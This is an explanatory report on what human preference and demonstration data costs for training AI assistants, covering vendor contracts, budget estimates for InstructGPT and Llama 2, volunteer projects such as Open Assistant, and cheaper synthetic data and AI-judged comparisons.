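According to Lambert, a developer first has to find a vendor with annotators available. Vendors can organise only a limited number at once, so they favour customers with large budgets, well-known names or the prospect of bigger orders later. Lambert compares this to getting NVIDIA's newest chips, where it helps to know the right people. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer, so the price of a first order is a poor guide to the price of later ones.

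The buyer and vendor then agree on detailed instructions, including what to prioritise and how to handle awkward cases, and book the work. Annotators for maths and code are in such demand that the buyer has to reserve them weeks ahead. A buyer whose new model is running late can't always postpone the work, because the vendor plans its workforce weeks or months in advance.

A typical contract delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks are mostly for calibration. The developer reviews the annotators' work, asks for changes, and expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. By week four or five, the new data should be visibly improving the model. Lambert estimates that a small contract like this costs about $500,000 and says prices for larger ones vary a lot.

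When a developer discards some of the data it paid for, each remaining example costs more. Suppose a $500,000 contract delivers 90,000 comparisons in six equal batches, at $5.56 each. If the developer throws out half of the first two batches, the remaining 75,000 comparisons cost $6.67 each.

A team buying for the first time may waste much more than that. Without a working training pipeline, it can't tell whether a batch has helped or what the vendor should change. The last weeks of data still arrive, and annotators keep comparing answers from a model the team doesn't trust. Hugging Face failed on a small paid data contract, according to a copy of a Lambert newsletter on the website Personal Learnings. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Lambert thinks even experienced buyers probably purchase millions of dollars' worth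 of this data that never reaches a final model.

The buyer also has to pay its own staff. When Llama 2 came out in 2023, Lambert guessed that one to three people could produce a good instruction-following model, but that RLHF like Meta's needed at least six to ten, partly because of the contracts and close contact with vendors. Lambert expected that number to fall over time.

### Why comparisons can't wait

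A batch of comparisons may be worth less if it arrives late, even if the annotators did the same work. A reward model learns from answers that the assistant gave at one point in its training. Reinforcement learning then changes the assistant's answers, and the reward model's scores become less reliable as those answers differ more from the ones it was trained on. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, call such a reward model "stale". Developers can train a new reward model on the latest answers, but this takes time and, if people do the judging, another round of annotation.

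The developer therefore has to be ready to use each batch as it arrives. If fixing its training code takes two months, the comparisons may cover mistakes that its newest model no longer makes.

Demonstrations aren't tied to a particular model, so a delay holds up the project but doesn't make the data less useful. The buyer can send back a bad batch and wait for a better one, or try a second vendor, which probably strengthens its negotiating position.

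### What one judgement costs

Lee and colleagues, *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) and *Skywork-Reward-V2* each give a price for a human judgement, but the prices measure different things.

| Price | Date | Basis | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.67 | 2023 | Google Cloud's list price for reading 304 words | Training annotators, the extra cost of experts |
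| $1.30 to $1.55 | 2022 | Anthropic's spending on crowdworkers, divided by the number of conversations | Everything except the workers' labour, including recruitment, review and any vendor's margin |
| $0.10 to $0.70 | 2025 | Skywork's own estimate for a small team of trained annotators | Unpaid work by some of the researchers, any vendor's margin |

The $0.67 price is based on the number of words people had to read. Google Cloud charged between $90 and $129 for 1,000 units of 50 words, which averages about $0.11 per unit. Lee and colleagues needed people to read a Reddit post and two summaries, which came to 304 words, or about six units. Google's list price should cover its overheads and profit, but it is for simple classification, and longer answers would cost more.

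Banerjee and colleagues worked out their price from Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Crowdworkers on that project talked with a model, tried to make it behave badly, and rated how well they succeeded. Anthropic paid them at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 conversations, or 45,000 in the public version of the dataset. The result is therefore the price of a short conversation with a rating, not of a choice between two answers. It fits the piece rates on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers received $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 each.

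Banerjee and colleagues use $1.30 per pair as a cautious estimate of the cost of collecting similar data again. They apply it to several datasets, including HelpSteer3, which must have cost considerably more because it used specialist annotators and repeated reviews.

The Anthropic researchers add that engineering, model training and computing raised the cost of their dataset at least tenfold. That would be at least $600,000, or $13 per conversation. Much of this expense wouldn't grow with the number of conversations, so multiplying a larger project's labour costs by ten would probably overestimate its total cost. A small project could easily spend more on its own engineers than on annotators.

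Skywork's in-house annotators produced about 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for roughly nine months, or between 78,000 and 117,000 in total, for somewhere between $8,000 and $82,000. The price was low partly because AI models checked facts and code in advance, so annotators had less to do. The work was also slow compared with collection for Llama 2, when Meta received almost 250,000 comparisons in the last week. A developer that needs data that fast has to pay a vendor that can supply the people.

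At $40 an hour, $0.67 pays for one minute of work and $1.30 for about two. That's enough time to compare two short summaries, but people comparing long answers to deliberately difficult requests took an average of 419 seconds, which would cost $4.66 at the same rate.

Expert judgements cost even more. Sarr (2025), in *The Economics of Alignment*, puts the price at $5 to $50 per comparison for specialists and over $100 for those with rare expertise, and estimates that quality control, management and platform fees can double or triple the direct cost. Sarr doesn't give a source for these figures, but they are plausible given what professionals earn. For example, six minutes of a doctor's time at $90 an hour costs $9 before quality control.

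### A budget at InstructGPT's scale

OpenAI hasn't published what it spent on InstructGPT's data, but the size of the dataset allows a rough estimate. Training used about 13,000 demonstrations and 33,000 rankings. If a demonstration takes 30 minutes, a ranking takes ten, and the developer pays $40 an hour, the labor would cost about $480,000.

| | Number | Minutes each | Hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
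| Demonstrations | 13,000 | 30 | 6,500 | $260,000 |
| Rankings | 33,000 | 10 | 5,500 | $220,000 |
| Total | | | 12,000 | $480,000 |
| Total if the developer rejects a third of the work | | | 18,000 | $720,000 |

The last row assumes that the developer pays for rejected work and keeps two-thirds of what it buys, so it has to order one and a half times as much as it needs. A team of 40 people, each working 40 hours a week, would need seven and a half weeks for 12,000 hours, or about eleven weeks for 18,000.

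At these rates, a demonstration costs $20 and a ranking $6.67. A ranking of four answers gives six comparisons, at $1.11 each, and a ranking of nine gives 36, at $0.19 each. These costs are close to the published prices for a single judgement, but comparisons from the same ranking overlap, so each is worth less than a separate judgement.

The total depends heavily on the time per item, which is a guess. Many of InstructGPT's written answers were only a sentence long, so 30 minutes per demonstration is probably too long. At ten minutes, the total falls to about $307,000. Ten minutes may be too short for a ranking, though, because annotators also had to rate every answer and fill in a list of questions about it. If rankings and demonstrations each took 30 minutes, the total would be $920,000.

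The hourly rate is also uncertain. The $40 has to cover both the worker and the vendor, but the median advertised pay for AI training work is $50. If a vendor paid its workers $50 and charged $75, the 12,000 hours would cost $900,000. The gap between pay and price can be much wider. OpenAI paid Sama at least six times what workers in Kenya took home for labelling harmful text.

Even so, most versions of this budget come to less than a million dollars. In 2022 a well-funded start-up could have afforded that, but a typical university group could not. A project with the money would also have needed people who knew how to spend it.

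The same money buys far fewer of the tasks that developers commission in 2026. If a specialist needs four hours to write a difficult prompt, an ideal answer and a rubric, and another specialist spends an hour checking them, each finished task costs $450 at $90 an hour. A thousand such tasks cost $450,000, nearly as much as the whole InstructGPT budget. Developers buy fewer ordinary demonstrations because models can now do the cheap tasks themselves, but the harder tasks they still commission have raised the cost of human data.

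### What Llama 2's comparisons might have cost

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 and hasn't said what it paid. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, from Lambert's newsletter, estimates about $8 million. The published unit prices give much lower totals:

| Basis | Price per comparison | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork's estimate | $0.10 to $0.70 | $0.14 million to $0.99 million |
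| Google Cloud's price list | $0.67 | $0.95 million |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | $1.30 to $1.55 | $1.84 million to $2.20 million |
| Lambert's estimate | $5.64 | $8 million |

In a similar calculation, Sarr estimates that one million comparisons would cost $300,000 to $670,000, not counting management, quality control or the annotation platform.

Lambert's figure is rough but looks closer to the truth, because it starts from what vendors were charging, whereas the lower prices come from simpler tasks. Lambert first estimated about $20 million, then corrected the figure after noticing a confusion between prompts and turns of conversation. With about four turns per prompt, fixing that alone would give $5 million, so the correction must have involved something else as well.

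The answers that Meta's annotators compared averaged 234 tokens, so two of them contain about 350 words. That is more than the post and both summaries that Google's $0.67 would have covered, and at the same price per word, just reading the answers would cost $0.77. The annotator also had to write the prompt and keep track of the conversation. At $40 an hour, $5.64 pays for about eight and a half minutes, which seems reasonable for all this work once the vendor has taken its share.

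Interconnects estimates that the whole Llama 2 project cost $20 million to $45 million. If that figure and the estimate for preference data are both right, preference data made up 18% to 40% of the total. That is a much larger share than Ouyang and colleagues' account of InstructGPT implies, since their data and all their training runs together cost a fraction of what GPT-3 cost.

### What developers spend and what vendors earn

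Developers rarely publish what they pay for human data. In a newsletter copied on Personal Learnings, Lambert suggests that Meta probably spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data for a single final model, and possibly more on experiments and evaluation. Lambert based this on the Llama 2 figures and on rumours, so it isn't independent evidence for the $8 million estimate.

The revenue of data vendors gives a better idea of the total. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang) cites a Bloomberg report that Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. Some of that revenue comes from work unrelated to assistants, such as labelling images for self-driving cars.

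In the summer of 2026, Mercor was paying its contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year if that pace lasted. This is a rough lower limit on what its customers spend, since Mercor would otherwise lose money on every hour it sells. At that pace, Mercor would pay its contractors more in a year than Scale earned from all its customers in 2024.

This growth came while AI models were taking over much of the routine writing. Lambert explains that the leading developers still see human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people are still needed for the hardest tasks and for establishing which answers are correct.

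### Does human data cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang argue that human data probably costs more than the computing used to train the most advanced models. They compared the combined estimated 2024 revenue of major data vendors, including Scale, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the reported computing costs of leading models released that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. The vendors' revenue was about 3.1 times as high.

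The two totals cover different activities. The vendors' revenue includes sales to every customer, for every model and every experiment, while the computing total includes only the final training runs of a few models. It leaves out failed runs, smaller models, research experiments and the purchase of the data centres. Google, a large buyer of human data, has no model on the list. If the missing computing costs were more than 2.1 times the cost of the final runs, including them would make the computing total larger than the vendors' revenue.

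Some of the omissions lower the ratio instead. Vendors' revenue excludes the pay of annotators whom developers employ directly, and the final runs seem to include the expensive first stage of training on internet text. A comparison with post-training alone, the later stages that use human data, would therefore produce a higher ratio. But it still wouldn't show what any one developer spends on data and computing, because nobody has matched a developer's data purchases with its own computing costs.

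Zhu and Kang also report that the cost of data labelling grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew only 1.3-fold. They attribute much of the increase to Mercor, whose annualised revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million. Adding $99 million to a total that includes Scale's $870 million wouldn't come close to multiplying it by 88, so the figure is probably an average of the companies' growth rates. Zhu and Kang don't expect such growth to continue.

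The comparison leaves out the text used to train base models, because developers took most of it from the internet for free. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate that paying people just $3.85 an hour to write that text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

Two case studies come closer to comparing the cost of data with the cost of the computing that uses it. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from a Chinese company, used about $500,000 of computing for reinforcement learning on some 140,000 examples. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples. Zhu and Kang assume that a human-made example costs $100.

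| Model | Computing | Data at $100 per example | Ratio | Price per example at which the costs are equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M1 | $500,000 | $14 million | 28 | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL | $360 | $60,000 | 167 | $0.60 |

The $14 million is what human labelling would have cost at the assumed price. MiniMax hasn't published its labelling costs, and it could have obtained many of the examples more cheaply. The comparison with computing costs for MiniMax-M1 also depends heavily on the assumed price. At $0.67 each, its examples would cost about $94,000, less than a fifth of the cost of the computing. At $10 each, a tenth of Zhu and Kang's price, they would still cost nearly three times as much as the computing.

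Paying an expert to write and check a hard problem will almost always cost more than $3.57, so the claim holds up well for post-training that relies on new expert work. It also holds for small fine-tuning projects, where training on thousands of dollars' worth of annotation can take only a few dollars of computing. The evidence is too incomplete to support the claim for a leading developer's whole budget, including its experiments and the training of its base models.

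## What can volunteers, employees and users supply without payment?

Unpaid contributors can produce as much data as a contract worth hundreds of thousands of dollars would buy, if they have a reason other than money to take part. Volunteers for Open Assistant wrote more than 160,000 messages in about three months in early 2023. Other projects have relied on a workplace contest, free access to chatbots, or votes already cast on a forum. The developer saves on annotation but still pays for moderation and computing, and has less control over who contributes.

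### How Open Assistant grew its conversations

Yannic Kilcher, who makes popular YouTube videos about machine learning, led Open Assistant and recruited many of its volunteers. The project planned to follow InstructGPT's steps, but instead of pay, it promised a public leaderboard, and free merchandise for the most active volunteers.

The project's website gave each volunteer a small task, such as writing a prompt, answering one as if they were the assistant, or ranking other people's answers. Together, these tasks built a *conversation tree*, in which one prompt branches into several possible conversations. With the published settings, a tree was meant to reach nine messages. Here is how one could grow from the prompt about the neighbour's dog:

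1. A volunteer asks for the note.
2. Volunteers write two replies as the assistant.
3. Someone responds to each reply as the user, perhaps asking for a firmer tone.
4. Volunteers write two assistant replies to each of those responses.

The finished tree contains six assistant replies, which can all serve as demonstrations. They also form three pairs, so ranking the two replies in each pair yields three preference comparisons.

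At least three volunteers ranked each set of replies, and the project merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. The method counts how many people preferred each reply in every pair. It then accepts the majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. If two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, all three put C last, and a two-to-one majority puts A above B.

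Volunteers completed only 13,854 of the 70,642 conversation trees in the final dataset, according to OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2* page. Another 44,550 contain only a prompt that the project's lottery had not yet selected.

### Keeping out spam and ChatGPT

Because anyone could join, three volunteers reviewed each prompt and reply. They marked spam, hate speech and personal information, and rated qualities such as creativity and politeness. The website automatically deleted a reply that received more than four red flags and stopped a conversation tree if more than 25 people declined to continue it.

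Some volunteers pasted in answers from ChatGPT. The project banned those it caught and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", but acknowledged that some machine-written text probably remained.

Of the 208,584 messages in the final dataset, reviewers or moderators rejected 19,296, or about 9%. Common reasons included low quality and wrong language labels, so many of the rejected messages may have come from carelessness rather than sabotage. Software alone couldn't have identified them. An automatic detector gave deleted messages higher toxicity scores on average than kept ones, but even the deleted messages scored low, because a polite message can still be wrong.

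The website also encouraged longer messages with a progress bar under the text box, although the guidelines told volunteers to keep replies concise and not to rank them by length. Any extra length may have helped Open Assistant's data in tests judged by GPT-4, which favoured longer answers.

### What the volunteers produced, and who they were

Open Assistant's first public dataset, released in April 2023, had 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings and over 10,000 complete conversation trees. Kilcher and colleagues credit more than 13,500 volunteers, who averaged about 12 messages and 34 ratings each. *Open Assistant Release* (Stanley, 2023) reports over 50,000 pairs of instructions and responses, which met the project's first goal.

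If each message took five minutes to write, which is a guess, the volunteers spent about 13,500 hours on writing alone. At $40 an hour, that would have cost about $540,000, slightly more than the estimated labour cost of InstructGPT's dataset. However, a paying customer would have spent less on prompts that nobody answered.

Volunteers differ widely around these averages. A few enthusiasts can strongly influence such a dataset, and according to the paper, it probably over-represents the interests and values of the most active people. The paper reports that 89.1% of annotators were male and that their median age was 26. These figures seem to come from a survey of 270 people whom the project recruited on the chat platform Discord, so they may describe its keenest members better than its occasional ones.

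Almost 96% of the respondents were glad they had contributed and 62% enjoyed the tasks, though 41% found them repetitive. About two in five had never contributed to a community project of this kind before.

The mix of languages also depended on who heard about the project. English and Spanish make up 69% of the messages in the final set of complete trees. The project's founders thank a promoter named Carlos Santana for publicising the website to Spanish speakers, which may help explain why Spanish has twice as many messages as Russian. Ten of the 28 languages have fewer than 100 messages. Arabic has 80 and Korean has 24, both fewer than Esperanto's 295. Open Assistant could appeal for more Arabic speakers but could not hire them, as a paid project could have.

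### How good were the models?

In the first version of their paper, Kilcher and colleagues reported that people preferred Open Assistant's replies 48.3% of the time and those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, 51.7% of the time. This suggested that volunteers had nearly matched OpenAI in a few months.

Heise's *OpenAssistant* article was more sceptical. The model in the comparison was built on Pythia 12B, a fairly weak base model, and removing some unusually favourable examples would have lowered its share to about 40%. Heise also suggested that people may have liked it partly because it refused less often than ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, the judges were volunteers, and some may have wanted the project to succeed.

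The published paper drops this comparison from its summary and claims only that the data led to "consistent improvements on standard benchmarks over respective base models". Even this is slightly too strong:

| Model | Reading and common-sense tests (%) | Chat rating from an AI judge | OpenAI's test collection (%) | Coding problems solved (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 12B, base model | 60.33 | – | – | – |
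| Pythia 12B, Open Assistant | 60.28 | 997 | 10 | 10 |
| Falcon 40B, base model | 72.29 | – | – | – |
| Falcon 40B, top-ranked Open Assistant conversations | 74.04 | 1192 | 26 | 9 |
| Falcon 40B, mixture of datasets | 74.40 | 1053 | 44 | 13 |
| LLaMA 30B, Open Assistant, SFT | 68.03 | 979 | 52 | 20 |
| LLaMA 30B, Open Assistant, RLHF | 68.51 | 1068 | 51 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | – | 1110 | 87 | 72 |

Pythia's score on the first set of tests barely fell. The paper has no score for the LLaMA 30B base model, so it compares the fine-tuned versions with the larger 65B base model, which scored 67.24%.

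One Falcon model got a higher chat rating than ChatGPT but solved an eighth as many coding problems. Training on volunteers' conversations could evidently make a model chat in a way that a judge liked, but none of these models came close to ChatGPT at programming. Training on the mixture gave better results on OpenAI's tests than training on the top-ranked conversations, and only about a third of the mixture's examples came from Open Assistant.

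The preference data was less successful. RLHF raised LLaMA's chat rating but lowered its coding score, whereas OpenAI had reported a large and uniform improvement. The founders suspect this was partly because they changed their original plan. They trained their reward models on rankings of human-written answers, which they were already collecting for quality control, whereas InstructGPT's annotators had ranked the model's own answers. A reward model trained to distinguish good volunteers' answers from careless ones may not detect the mistakes a language model typically makes. This could also help explain why Open Assistant's reward model barely beat guessing on the comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2.

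### Why the project ended

Kilcher announced the end of Open Assistant in a video on 24 October 2023. Willison writes in *OpenAssistant is Completed* that the founders ended the project because they could no longer justify the work of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams.

Some supporters were angry. In *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, a post on the project's GitHub page, JuliaBonita blamed weak leadership and months of poor communication. Someone replied on behalf of the project that the founders all had jobs, companies or other projects, and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to take over.

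Contributors had also lost interest. Volunteers added about 1,900 messages a day between mid-January and 12 April 2023, but only about 230 a day from then until the final dataset closed on 5 November. By then, people who wanted a free chatbot had many other choices, and the excitement that followed ChatGPT's release had faded.

In the Super Data Science Podcast's *OpenAssistant* (2023), Kilcher said that the data mattered more than the models because anyone could now train a model. The dataset has stayed in use longer than the models. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst* downloads it for the company's training software, and *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) still tests on an Open Assistant task. A volunteer campaign can therefore leave a useful set of demonstrations even if it lasts less than a year. It is less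 suited to on-policy comparisons, because volunteers would have to return each time the model changed.

### Other ways to collect data without paying annotators

Most of the alternatives use something people are already doing. They differ in what contributors get in return and in how well the data suits training an assistant.

| Source | Size | Why people contribute | Main flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
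| Dolly | About 15,000 demonstrations | Their employer runs a contest | They all work for one company |
| ShareGPT | About 70,000 conversations in one 2023 training set | They want to show a chat to others | They didn't clearly agree to its use in training |
| WildChat | About a million conversations by 2024 | They get free access to ChatGPT | ChatGPT wrote the answers |
| Chatbot Arena | Over 240,000 votes by January 2024 | They get free access to leading models | They vote quickly and without instructions |
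| Stanford Human Preferences | 385,000 comparisons | They vote on a forum anyway | Their votes reward more than helpfulness |

**Employees.** The software company Databricks wanted an assistant that its customers could use commercially, but it had trained the first version of Dolly on Alpaca's examples. Those came from an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to build a competitor. Databricks therefore held a contest in which its 5,000 employees wrote new examples (SiliconANGLE, 2023). They answered open questions, such as why people like comedy films, and extracted or summarised information from Wikipedia. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), the chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, calls this "reverse Jeopardy".

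The dataset covers seven kinds of task. According to Search Engine Journal, employees were told to answer only questions they could reasonably be expected to get right. In a press release carried by Data Storage ASEAN, Databricks credits over 5,000 authors. That would be its whole workforce, so the number who took part may well be lower.

Databricks had much more control over its staff than Open Assistant had over strangers, and it could release the results under a licence that allows commercial use. But if each example took 20 minutes, the contest used 5,000 hours of staff time, worth $200,000 at $40 an hour and more at a software company's salaries. The company also can't ask its accountants and engineers to do this every month. The finished model followed instructions surprisingly well for its base model, but Microsoft's *databricks dolly v2 12b* page describes it as "not a state-of-the-art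 model".

**Shared and logged conversations.** ShareGPT was a browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a public link. In March 2023, Vicuna's developers trained the open assistant on about 70,000 of these conversations. Open Assistant then included almost 17,000 examples from Vicuna's data in its training mixture for Falcon. The prompts are real requests, which projects without customers lacked. But someone who shares a chat with friends hasn't necessarily agreed to let strangers train a model on it. ChatGPT also wrote the answers, so a company that uses them faces the restriction that Databricks had tried to avoid.

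WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT through a public website if they agreed to let their conversations be collected and released. This solves much of the consent problem, but the researchers have to pay for every answer, and users may still type in their own or other people's private details. The dataset contains no human-written answers or systematic preference comparisons, so it can replace prompts collected from customers but not the work of annotators.

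Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public voting site that shows users answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. Users bring their own prompts, so they know what they wanted. However, nobody trains them or checks their work, and they can vote with one click without reading both answers carefully. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had adapted for conversation. It ranked near the top, while the publicly released version ranked much lower. Votes like these are more useful for learning which style people enjoy than for finding factual mistakes.

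A voting site also compares models from many companies. If a developer's own model isn't among them, the votes have the same weakness for that developer as any comparison of other models' answers.

### Why training on forum votes backfired

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset turns votes on Reddit, a discussion website, into preference comparisons. It pairs comments on the same post and treats the higher-scoring one as better only if it was written later. Early comments have more time to collect votes, so if a later comment scores higher, readers probably preferred it.

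This rule produces a huge dataset for almost nothing, but Banerjee and colleagues found in 2026 that training on it made models worse. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred comments and then with DPO on the pairs. An AI judge compared the models' answers with reference answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Every model had a lower win rate than before this training. Models trained on HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed explicit guidelines, kept improving as the researchers added data.

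Banerjee and colleagues offer three likely explanations:

- Reddit scores reward humour, visibility and agreement with a community's norms as well as helpfulness.
- The training texts are forum comments, so the model learns to write like a forum user instead of an assistant.
- The trained models' answers varied more in length than those of any other model in the study, which suggests that the data gave them a less consistent example to follow.

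Limiting the data to certain subjects and filtering it by score didn't solve the problem, which the researchers take as a sign that the votes themselves are at fault. But their experiment can't fully separate the effect of the votes from that of the writing style, because each model first learned to imitate the comments. A reward model trained on the same pairs and used to judge an assistant's answers might do better. The researchers also used at most about 10,000 of the 385,000 pairs, though more pairs of the same kind seem unlikely to teach a model to write like an assistant.

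Forum votes can help developers choose demonstrations, as they did for LIMA, if the developers also filter out answers that don't sound like an assistant's.

### The costs that remain

A project with unpaid contributors still has costs, even if someone else covers them. Redmond AI gave Open Assistant computing to train its models, and Stability AI and Hugging Face gave it computing to run them. LAION, the nonprofit behind the project, wanted the assistant to run on one high-end consumer graphics card, but most volunteers still needed a website to try it. LAION also supplied legal advice, and more than 200 people contributed to the project's GitHub repository. Without these contributions, a project of this size would need a substantial budget before collecting any prompts.

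Preference data costs more to collect from volunteers than demonstrations do. For on-policy comparisons, a developer has to keep its latest model online while people judge it, and it pays for every answer, including answers to spam and to users who never vote. Demonstrations need only a website and people to check them.

Sites that give users something on every visit seem more likely to last than a campaign that depends on enthusiasm. Arena and the French government's chatbot comparison site, compar:IA, both offer free conversations with AI models, and both are still collecting votes in 2026. A government can pay for such a site as a public service without needing to sell the data. But the contributors are people who enjoy trying chatbots, so a developer that needs judgements from nurses or Korean speakers may have to recruit them separately.

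Permission is much easier to get before collection than afterwards. Open Assistant and Databricks told contributors what the project was for and released the results under licences that allow commercial use. Stanford Human Preferences was collected under Reddit's terms for software developers and has no formal licence, and the comments still belong to the people who wrote them. A university may accept that uncertainty for research, but a company planning to sell an assistant would probably want a lawyer's opinion, which could cost more than collecting the data did.

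## Can data made by AI models replace human data at lower cost?

*Synthetic data* consists of prompts, answers or judgements produced by an AI model instead of a person. It often costs about a cent per example, and for ordinary requests it now works roughly as well as human data. A model can do either of an annotator's two jobs, writing demonstrations or judging which of two answers is better. The saving depends on already having a capable model, which itself took human work to build.

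### Models that write prompts and answers

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write its own training examples:

1. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with one worked example.
2. A program showed GPT-3 eight tasks and asked it to continue the list. Six came from the human-written set and two from GPT-3's earlier output, which added variety.
3. GPT-3 wrote inputs and answers for each new task. For classification tasks it chose the label first and then wrote a text to fit. Without this step, it tended to produce only one kind of case, such as grammatical sentences for a task about spotting grammar errors.
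4. A program threw out tasks that closely resembled existing ones, and tasks about things GPT-3 couldn't process, such as pictures.

This produced 82,439 examples for about $600, or less than a cent each. When one of the researchers checked 200 of them, 92% of the instructions described a sensible task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable, and 54% of the examples had no faults. At that rate, each faultless example cost about 1.3 cents.

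GPT-3 still improved a lot after training on this flawed data. On 252 new everyday tasks, the fine-tuned model gave acceptable answers only five percentage points less often than an early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations. It also clearly beat versions of GPT-3 trained on existing research datasets. Two of the researchers, who had helped write the test tasks, judged the answers.

The improvement from adding more data of the same kind almost levelled off after 16,000 tasks. Better answers helped more, and the result improved by 10% when Wang and colleagues kept the tasks but had text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model, rewrite the answers.

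Taori and colleagues used that stronger model, text-davinci-003, from the start to generate Alpaca's training data. They gave it the same 175 human-written tasks and simplified the procedure, producing 52,000 examples for less than $500. The five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times, but the test was small and they had built Alpaca themselves. Alpaca also made up facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania instead of Dodoma.

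According to Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, synthetic data worked well in the later stages of training only once models of GPT-4's class arrived. Weaker models produce many bad examples, which a developer has to filter out or train on. In a sample of the data that *Self-Instruct* generated with GPT-3, only 54% of examples were valid in every field.

### Models that judge answers

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same steps as RLHF, except that an AI model makes the preference comparisons. Lee and colleagues tested it with pairs of answers that people had already judged. They trained one reward model on the human judgements and another on judgements of the same kind by Google's PaLM 2, so any difference between the two should come mostly from who did the judging.

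Researchers gave PaLM 2 instructions, a Reddit post and two summaries of the post. The model wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers then measured the probability it assigned to "1" and "2" as the better summary. They did this twice for each pair, with the order swapped, and averaged the results to reduce the effect of position. The largest PaLM 2 model favoured the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%.

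Lee and colleagues estimated the cost from GPT-4's prices in 2023, which were $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written. Each judgement took an average of 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of reasoning, and each pair needed two judgements. In dollars, that comes to

$$2 \times (830 \times 0.00003 + 61 \times 0.00006) \approx 0.057$$

or about $0.06 per pair, compared with $0.67 for a person. For the 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset, the bill would be about $5,500 instead of $62,000. Prices have since fallen a long way. At the mid-2026 rates that Banerjee and colleagues paid for Qwen-3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the same calculation gives about $0.0006.

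People then compared the finished models with each other and with a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning:

| Comparison | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, helpful conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI judgements against fine-tuning only | 71% | 63% |
| Human judgements against fine-tuning only | 73% | 64% |
| AI judgements against human judgements | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human judgements is statistically significant. In a third task, where users asked for something harmful, evaluators rated 88% of the answers harmless when the model was trained on AI judgements, 76% when it was trained on human judgements and 64% when it was only fine-tuned.

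Both kinds of training made summaries longer, and people may have liked the extra length itself. Correcting for length lowered the win rates for summaries to 59% with AI judgements and 61% with human ones, so the two remained about equal. Any careful reader can judge the tasks tested, but Lee and colleagues think trained human experts should remain the standard in areas such as medicine and law, because a model's biases could carry over into its judgements.

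The judge doesn't have to be much stronger than the model in training. With the smallest PaLM 2 as judge, the same size as the trained model, the win rate for summaries was 68%. In another version, the judge scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, with no separate reward model. For helpful conversation, the judge and the trained model started as the same model, and the trained model still won 66% of comparisons against its starting point. Scoring answers during training also avoids stale comparisons, since the judge always scores the latest answers.

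### What the same budget buys

If AI judgements are as good as human ones and much cheaper, they should be the better choice whenever money is limited. Banerjee and colleagues tested this by spending equal amounts on human and AI judgements. They trained the same three small base models as in their experiment with forum votes (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5), again using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The tasks were helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts.

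The synthetic conversations came from an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, which was given a random persona, such as a nurse on night shifts, and prompted to write what that person might ask an assistant. The same model wrote the assistant's replies, with two alternative answers at the end. Qwen-3-32B then compared the two answers 32 times, with their order shuffled, and the one it chose more often was labelled better. Filters for length, repetition and stock phrases removed roughly half of the raw output.

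Each pair cost $0.0102 for conversation and $0.0194 for summaries. Almost all of the money went on judging, with the votes costing $1,053 and writing the conversations about $16. Using a single vote per pair would have cut the cost to about $0.0005 per pair. The average vote agreed with the majority 92% of the time, so there is probably room to save.

For human data, the researchers used existing datasets and priced each comparison at $1.30. The difference in quantity is enormous:

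| Budget | Human comparisons | Synthetic, conversation | Synthetic, summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

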